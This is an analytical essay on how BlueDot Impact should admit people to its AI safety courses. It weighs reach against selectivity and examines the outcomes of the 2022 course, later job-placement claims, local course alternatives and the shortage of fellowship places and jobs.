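In 2024 BlueDot's staff debated two admissions policies, which Jones words as "we want to make sure everyone good can take the course" and "we want only good people on the course". The worst mistake under the first is to turn away someone good, and under the second it is to let in someone unsuitable. BlueDot had rarely had to choose between them because a shortage of facilitators usually capped places, but Jones thought the choice would matter more as Teaching Fellows added places.

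### The argument for reach

A higher bar helps only if it mainly keeps out weak applicants. Among the people BlueDot admitted in March 2024, application ratings barely predicted who would do well, so a higher bar would probably have kept out many good people too. Jones wanted staff to think harder about what their strategy should be if they could not predict who would do well.

The argument also depends on rejection causing a large loss. A weak participant takes up one place for a few weeks, whereas a good applicant who gives up after a rejection might have spent a whole career on AI safety. But a BlueDot staff member has said that the organisation often accepts people on their third or fourth application, once they have improved. The same person said that many of the promising people BlueDot misses are bad at written applications. The chance to reapply doesn't help people who give up after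 a rejection. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) recommends tailoring rejection letters so that people who would suit the field can see a way into it.

The last part of the argument is that the field is far too small. In late 2025 BlueDot Impact estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and said the number must reach 100,000 by 2030 to prevent the worst outcomes, which would require the field to more than double every year. BlueDot does not explain how it arrived at 100,000, and its recruitment page from around the same time, *Work with us*, says only that AI safety needs "thousands more people".

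Even if the target is right, the field may need particular kinds of people more than it needs large numbers. BlueDot announced the target in an appeal for experienced company founders, whom it prefers to "junior talent".

### The argument for selectivity

In a discussion group of six to eight, each participant strongly affects what the others get from the course. BlueDot Impact tells applicants that AGI Strategy is not for passive learners. Jones reports that one participant with poor equipment or a bad connection makes sessions significantly worse for the others. Jones also reports that undergraduates made a disproportionate number of the requests to switch groups that staff had to handle by hand.

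BlueDot does not seem to have measured how much a disengaged participant harms the rest of the group, and the right admissions bar depends heavily on this. Suppose a good participant gets the full benefit of the course, while a disengaged one gets nothing and reduces the benefit to each of seven others by 5%. Together, the seven lose 35% of one full benefit, so an extra applicant is worth admitting only if they have at least a 26% chance of being a good participant. If each of the others loses 1% instead, a 7% chance is enough.

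BlueDot can also limit the harm after people start. It already closes shrinking cohorts, and Jones planned to be stricter about removing people who kept missing sessions. This lets BlueDot judge people by what they do on the course, which may be more reliable than judging their applications. BlueDot still has to find and pay for the extra places, and it cannot undo the sessions that went badly.

Two further arguments for selectivity are that course places cost money and that the fellowships and jobs people move on to are scarce. Both can be checked against evidence, starting with what people did after taking the 2022 alignment course.

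### What the 2022 participants did next

Staff estimated that 18 (5%) of the 342 people offered places already worked on AI safety, based on their CVs, LinkedIn profiles and stated plans. About two years later, staff looked up all 342 online for signs of work motivated by AI safety and sent a survey. They counted 123 people working roughly full-time in the field, an increase of 105. BlueDot gives the 123 as 37% of the total, but it is 36%.

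Twenty of the 105 had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied. They planned to do something else or had no career plans. BlueDot compared their applications with their later work and survey answers, and concluded that most would not have entered the field without the course. The other 85 already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans. BlueDot says the course helped them find suitable roles sooner and do better work in them, but it does not estimate how much sooner.

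The course cost about £150,000 (£440 a place), so if it was responsible for all 20 entrants, each cost about £7,500. BlueDot claims credit for only "most" of the 20, and if that means 15, the cost rises to £10,000 each. These figures leave out the help given to the other 85. If the course brought each of them into the field six months earlier, it added about 42 years of work, which could easily be worth more than the first two years of the 20 new careers. The figures also leave out participants' time. At 40 hours each, 342 people would have spent nearly 14,000 hours on the course, or almost 700 hours per entrant.

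Whether to expand depends on what the extra places would achieve, which may differ from the average for existing places. If BlueDot fills its places with the best applicants first, the extra places would produce fewer entrants each. At half the current rate, each extra entrant would cost about £15,000. But if BlueDot's ratings are poor at identifying future entrants, the extra places should do about as well as the existing ones, and the cost would stay near £7,500.

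The 20 entrants also had the kind of application BlueDot now tends to reject. People who already have a plan and are acting on it are more likely to end up in AI safety, but many would get there without the course. Selecting them can raise the share of graduates in the field while lowering the number who are there because of the course. BlueDot does not say how many of the 342 began with no interest in the field, so the size of this effect is unclear. The 20 entrants would be half of that group if it had 40 people, but a tenth if it had 200.

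BlueDot's lack of a comparison group is a larger weakness. ChatGPT came out between the course and the follow-up, and interest in AI safety grew quickly, so some of the 20 might have changed careers anyway. People who credit the course may also have been more likely to answer the survey. BlueDot could have used the same online search to look up the 108 applicants who received no offer. They were presumably weaker or less committed on average, so the comparison would probably have overstated the course's effect. But if a similar share of them had entered the field, that would have been strong evidence that the course made little difference.

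Other programmes may count some of the same people. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of nine later-stage fellowships, found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. About 80% were still working in AI safety, according to preliminary results, which is more than twice BlueDot's 36%. But later-stage fellowships choose people who are already committed, and the analysis had not yet examined how many would have stayed in the field without a fellowship.

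### Later claims about jobs

BlueDot's later figures sound similar to those for 2022, but they count different things.

| Date | People counted | Out of | Time since the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety | 342 offered a place in 2022 | About two years |
| 2025 | Around 1,000 in "high-impact jobs" | About 5,000 trained | Up to about three years |
| 2026 | "Hundreds" at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute | Over 7,000 trained | Not stated |
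| November 2026 | 25% who "land impactful roles" | Graduates | Within six months |

The 2025 figure, which BlueDot Impact gave when announcing its new courses, works out at 20%. It covers biosecurity as well as AI, and includes people who had only recently finished. BlueDot does not define a high-impact job or say whether it excluded people who already had one when they applied. Within months, it estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety. If all 1,000 graduates in high-impact jobs were among them, BlueDot's alumni would have been half the field. They probably were not, and "high-impact" seems to cover much more than full-time work on AI safety.

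The 2026 wording, from BlueDot Impact's profile on a jobs site, lists only three employers, so it is consistent with the earlier figure of 1,000. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ many people who build and sell AI rather than make it safer, and BlueDot does not say what its graduates do there.

The newest claim, on BlueDot Impact's homepage, appears to count people who move into new roles soon after a course, rather than everyone who holds such a role at a given moment. It covers only people who completed a course, whereas the 2022 figure covers everyone who received an offer. If the groups were the same, a quarter within six months would be impressive compared with 36% after two years. But if only 60% of those accepted finish, 25% of graduates is 15% of everyone accepted. An "impactful role" might also include a fellowship or a project that BlueDot funds itself.

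The later figures don't separate people who changed direction because of a course from those who were already planning to enter the field. In 2022 the 20 entrants were about 16% of those working in the field at the follow-up. At the same rate, about 160 of the 1,000 people in the 2025 claim would be working in the field because of BlueDot. The real share could be higher if the teaching has improved, or lower if BlueDot now selects more committed people.

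BlueDot Impact said in a 2025 job advertisement that it planned to place 1,000 people in high-impact roles that year and bring AI safety education to millions. It does not seem to have published the results. BlueDot trained roughly 2,600 people a year on average across 2025 and 2026. If it trained that many in 2025, meeting the placement target would have required placing about 38% of them.

BlueDot wants 100,000 people working in the field. Even at the most favourable placement rate, 25%, it would need about 390,000 graduates to add 98,000 people. That would take 39 years at 10,000 participants a year, the rate it hopes to reach. Admitting a few more applicants to each course would do little to meet a target of this size, so most of the growth would have to come from elsewhere.

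### Reaching people without giving them a place

BlueDot avoids part of the choice by keeping its reading open to everyone and restricting the things that take staff time or money. Newcomers can take *The Future of AI*, which BlueDot now advertises as 90 minutes long, without applying. (BlueDot's aim of reaching 100,000 people a year with it is separate from its target of 100,000 workers.)

Other groups can also teach the longer courses. Under BlueDot Impact's *Running Versions of Our Courses (2026)*, anyone can use and adapt the materials without asking, provided they credit BlueDot and make clear who is running the course. BlueDot supplies discussion plans and facilitator training materials, asks to hear about outstanding participants, and may pay for a venue, snacks or a stipend for especially talented groups. It does not host the software for them. About 100 local groups used its curricula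 in 2024 without active encouragement, according to BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*.

Local courses give rejected applicants another way into the field, but there is little evidence on how good they are. AI Safety Collab (2025), which helps local groups run courses and offers BlueDot's governance curriculum as one of its two tracks, reports that 63% of participants completed its earlier rounds. By one local organiser's count, its volunteers had taught about 400 people for little more than the cost of a Zoom account. That is far cheaper than £440 a place, though it leaves out the value of the volunteers' time. AI Safety Collab does not report how many participants later worked in the field.

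The same organiser complained in 2025 that funders and experienced colleagues discouraged new local courses by asking why people could not just go to BlueDot. Local groups can take people BlueDot rejects, try other ways of teaching, and give their organisers useful experience. BlueDot's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, agreed with much of this and said a rival would push BlueDot to improve.

How much a rejected applicant loses depends on what a cohort adds to the reading. In *AI strategy career pipeline*, an online discussion, someone who facilitated in early 2022 estimated that the curriculum provided about 90% of the course's value, and advised people to start reading rather than wait for a place. That may be right for people who finish, but most people who start an online course alone don't. If 10% finish alone and get 90% of the benefit, while 70% finish in a cohort and get the full benefit,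 the average person gets nearly eight times as much from a cohort as from studying alone. Rejected applicants are probably more determined than typical online learners. If half of them finished alone, they would get only about one and a half times as much from a cohort on average.

A place now also gives participants access to BlueDot's community, individual advice and grants. BlueDot spends much more on the few people it selects for large grants than on an ordinary participant. Grants for changing careers, starting projects or working in the media range from $20,000 to $200,000, while rapid grants for small projects go up to $20,000. If the $12.6M BlueDot has awarded had all gone to the larger grants, it would have paid for between 63 and 630 of them, while BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people.

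The in-person programmes are even narrower. BlueDot Impact wants participants in Incubator Week, its week for would-be founders, to already work in or near the field and have a co-founder. In its first two months, AGI Strategy attracted 15 founders who had each raised more than $1M for earlier ventures, and BlueDot invited a handful of them to incubator weeks. At MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, Erwan has also offered to supervise projects on recruiting from particular groups. MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)* lists elite military units and winners of mathematics olympiads among its examples.

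### Whether the field has room for them

The fellowships that people often apply to after a BlueDot course reject nearly all applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 received offers, or 5.7%. Mentors ranked 189 people they would consider taking, so 63 went on a waiting list. More than half of all applicants got no further than the first stage, mostly because of their scores from a language model, and were never reviewed by a mentor. Pivotal, another research fellowship, accepts about 3% of applicants and says similar programmes accept 1% to 5%.

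Low acceptance rates somewhat exaggerate the shortage of places, because people apply to several programmes. One applicant, yeedrag, applied to seven in 2025, spent about 60 hours on the applications and received three offers, including one from a programme that reportedly accepted about 1% of applicants. Programmes have also expanded, and a 2026 review of hiring needs found that many had accepted fewer people than they had room for. Since thousands of people apply, this suggests that a lack of space is not the only constraint.

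Employers describe a similar mismatch. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), based on interviews with 18 experienced people trying to enter the field and seven people involved in hiring, reports that one job drew 670 applications, yet posts stayed open for months. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people in a round who looked qualified to go further, while others found that impressive CVs did not predict good work in trials. Seven of the 18 eventually could not justify spending more time trying. The interviews are too few to establish how common such experiences are, but they make it hard to argue that employers mainly lack applicants.

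In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* (2026), hiring managers said they most needed people who could lead work independently and cared about the risks, and that they would accept experience from outside AI safety. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) found shortages of potential chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. Several respondents thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, enough background for jobs other than technical research. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, from the same survey, BlueDot courses came first among the training programmes respondents recommended.

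This evidence favours admitting more people with skills that employers cannot find, even if they know little about AI safety when they apply. It gives less support to admitting more students who want the same research fellowships. Some of those students might turn out better than the people now getting in, and others might start organisations that create new jobs, which BlueDot is trying to encourage with its grants and incubator weeks.

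The scarcity of jobs also affects the £7,500 estimate. If one of the 20 entrants took a job that would otherwise have stayed empty, the field gained a worker. But it gained little if an equally good candidate would have taken the job, even though BlueDot was right that the entrant would not have been there without the course. Employers were not asked in the 2022 follow-up whom they would have hired instead.
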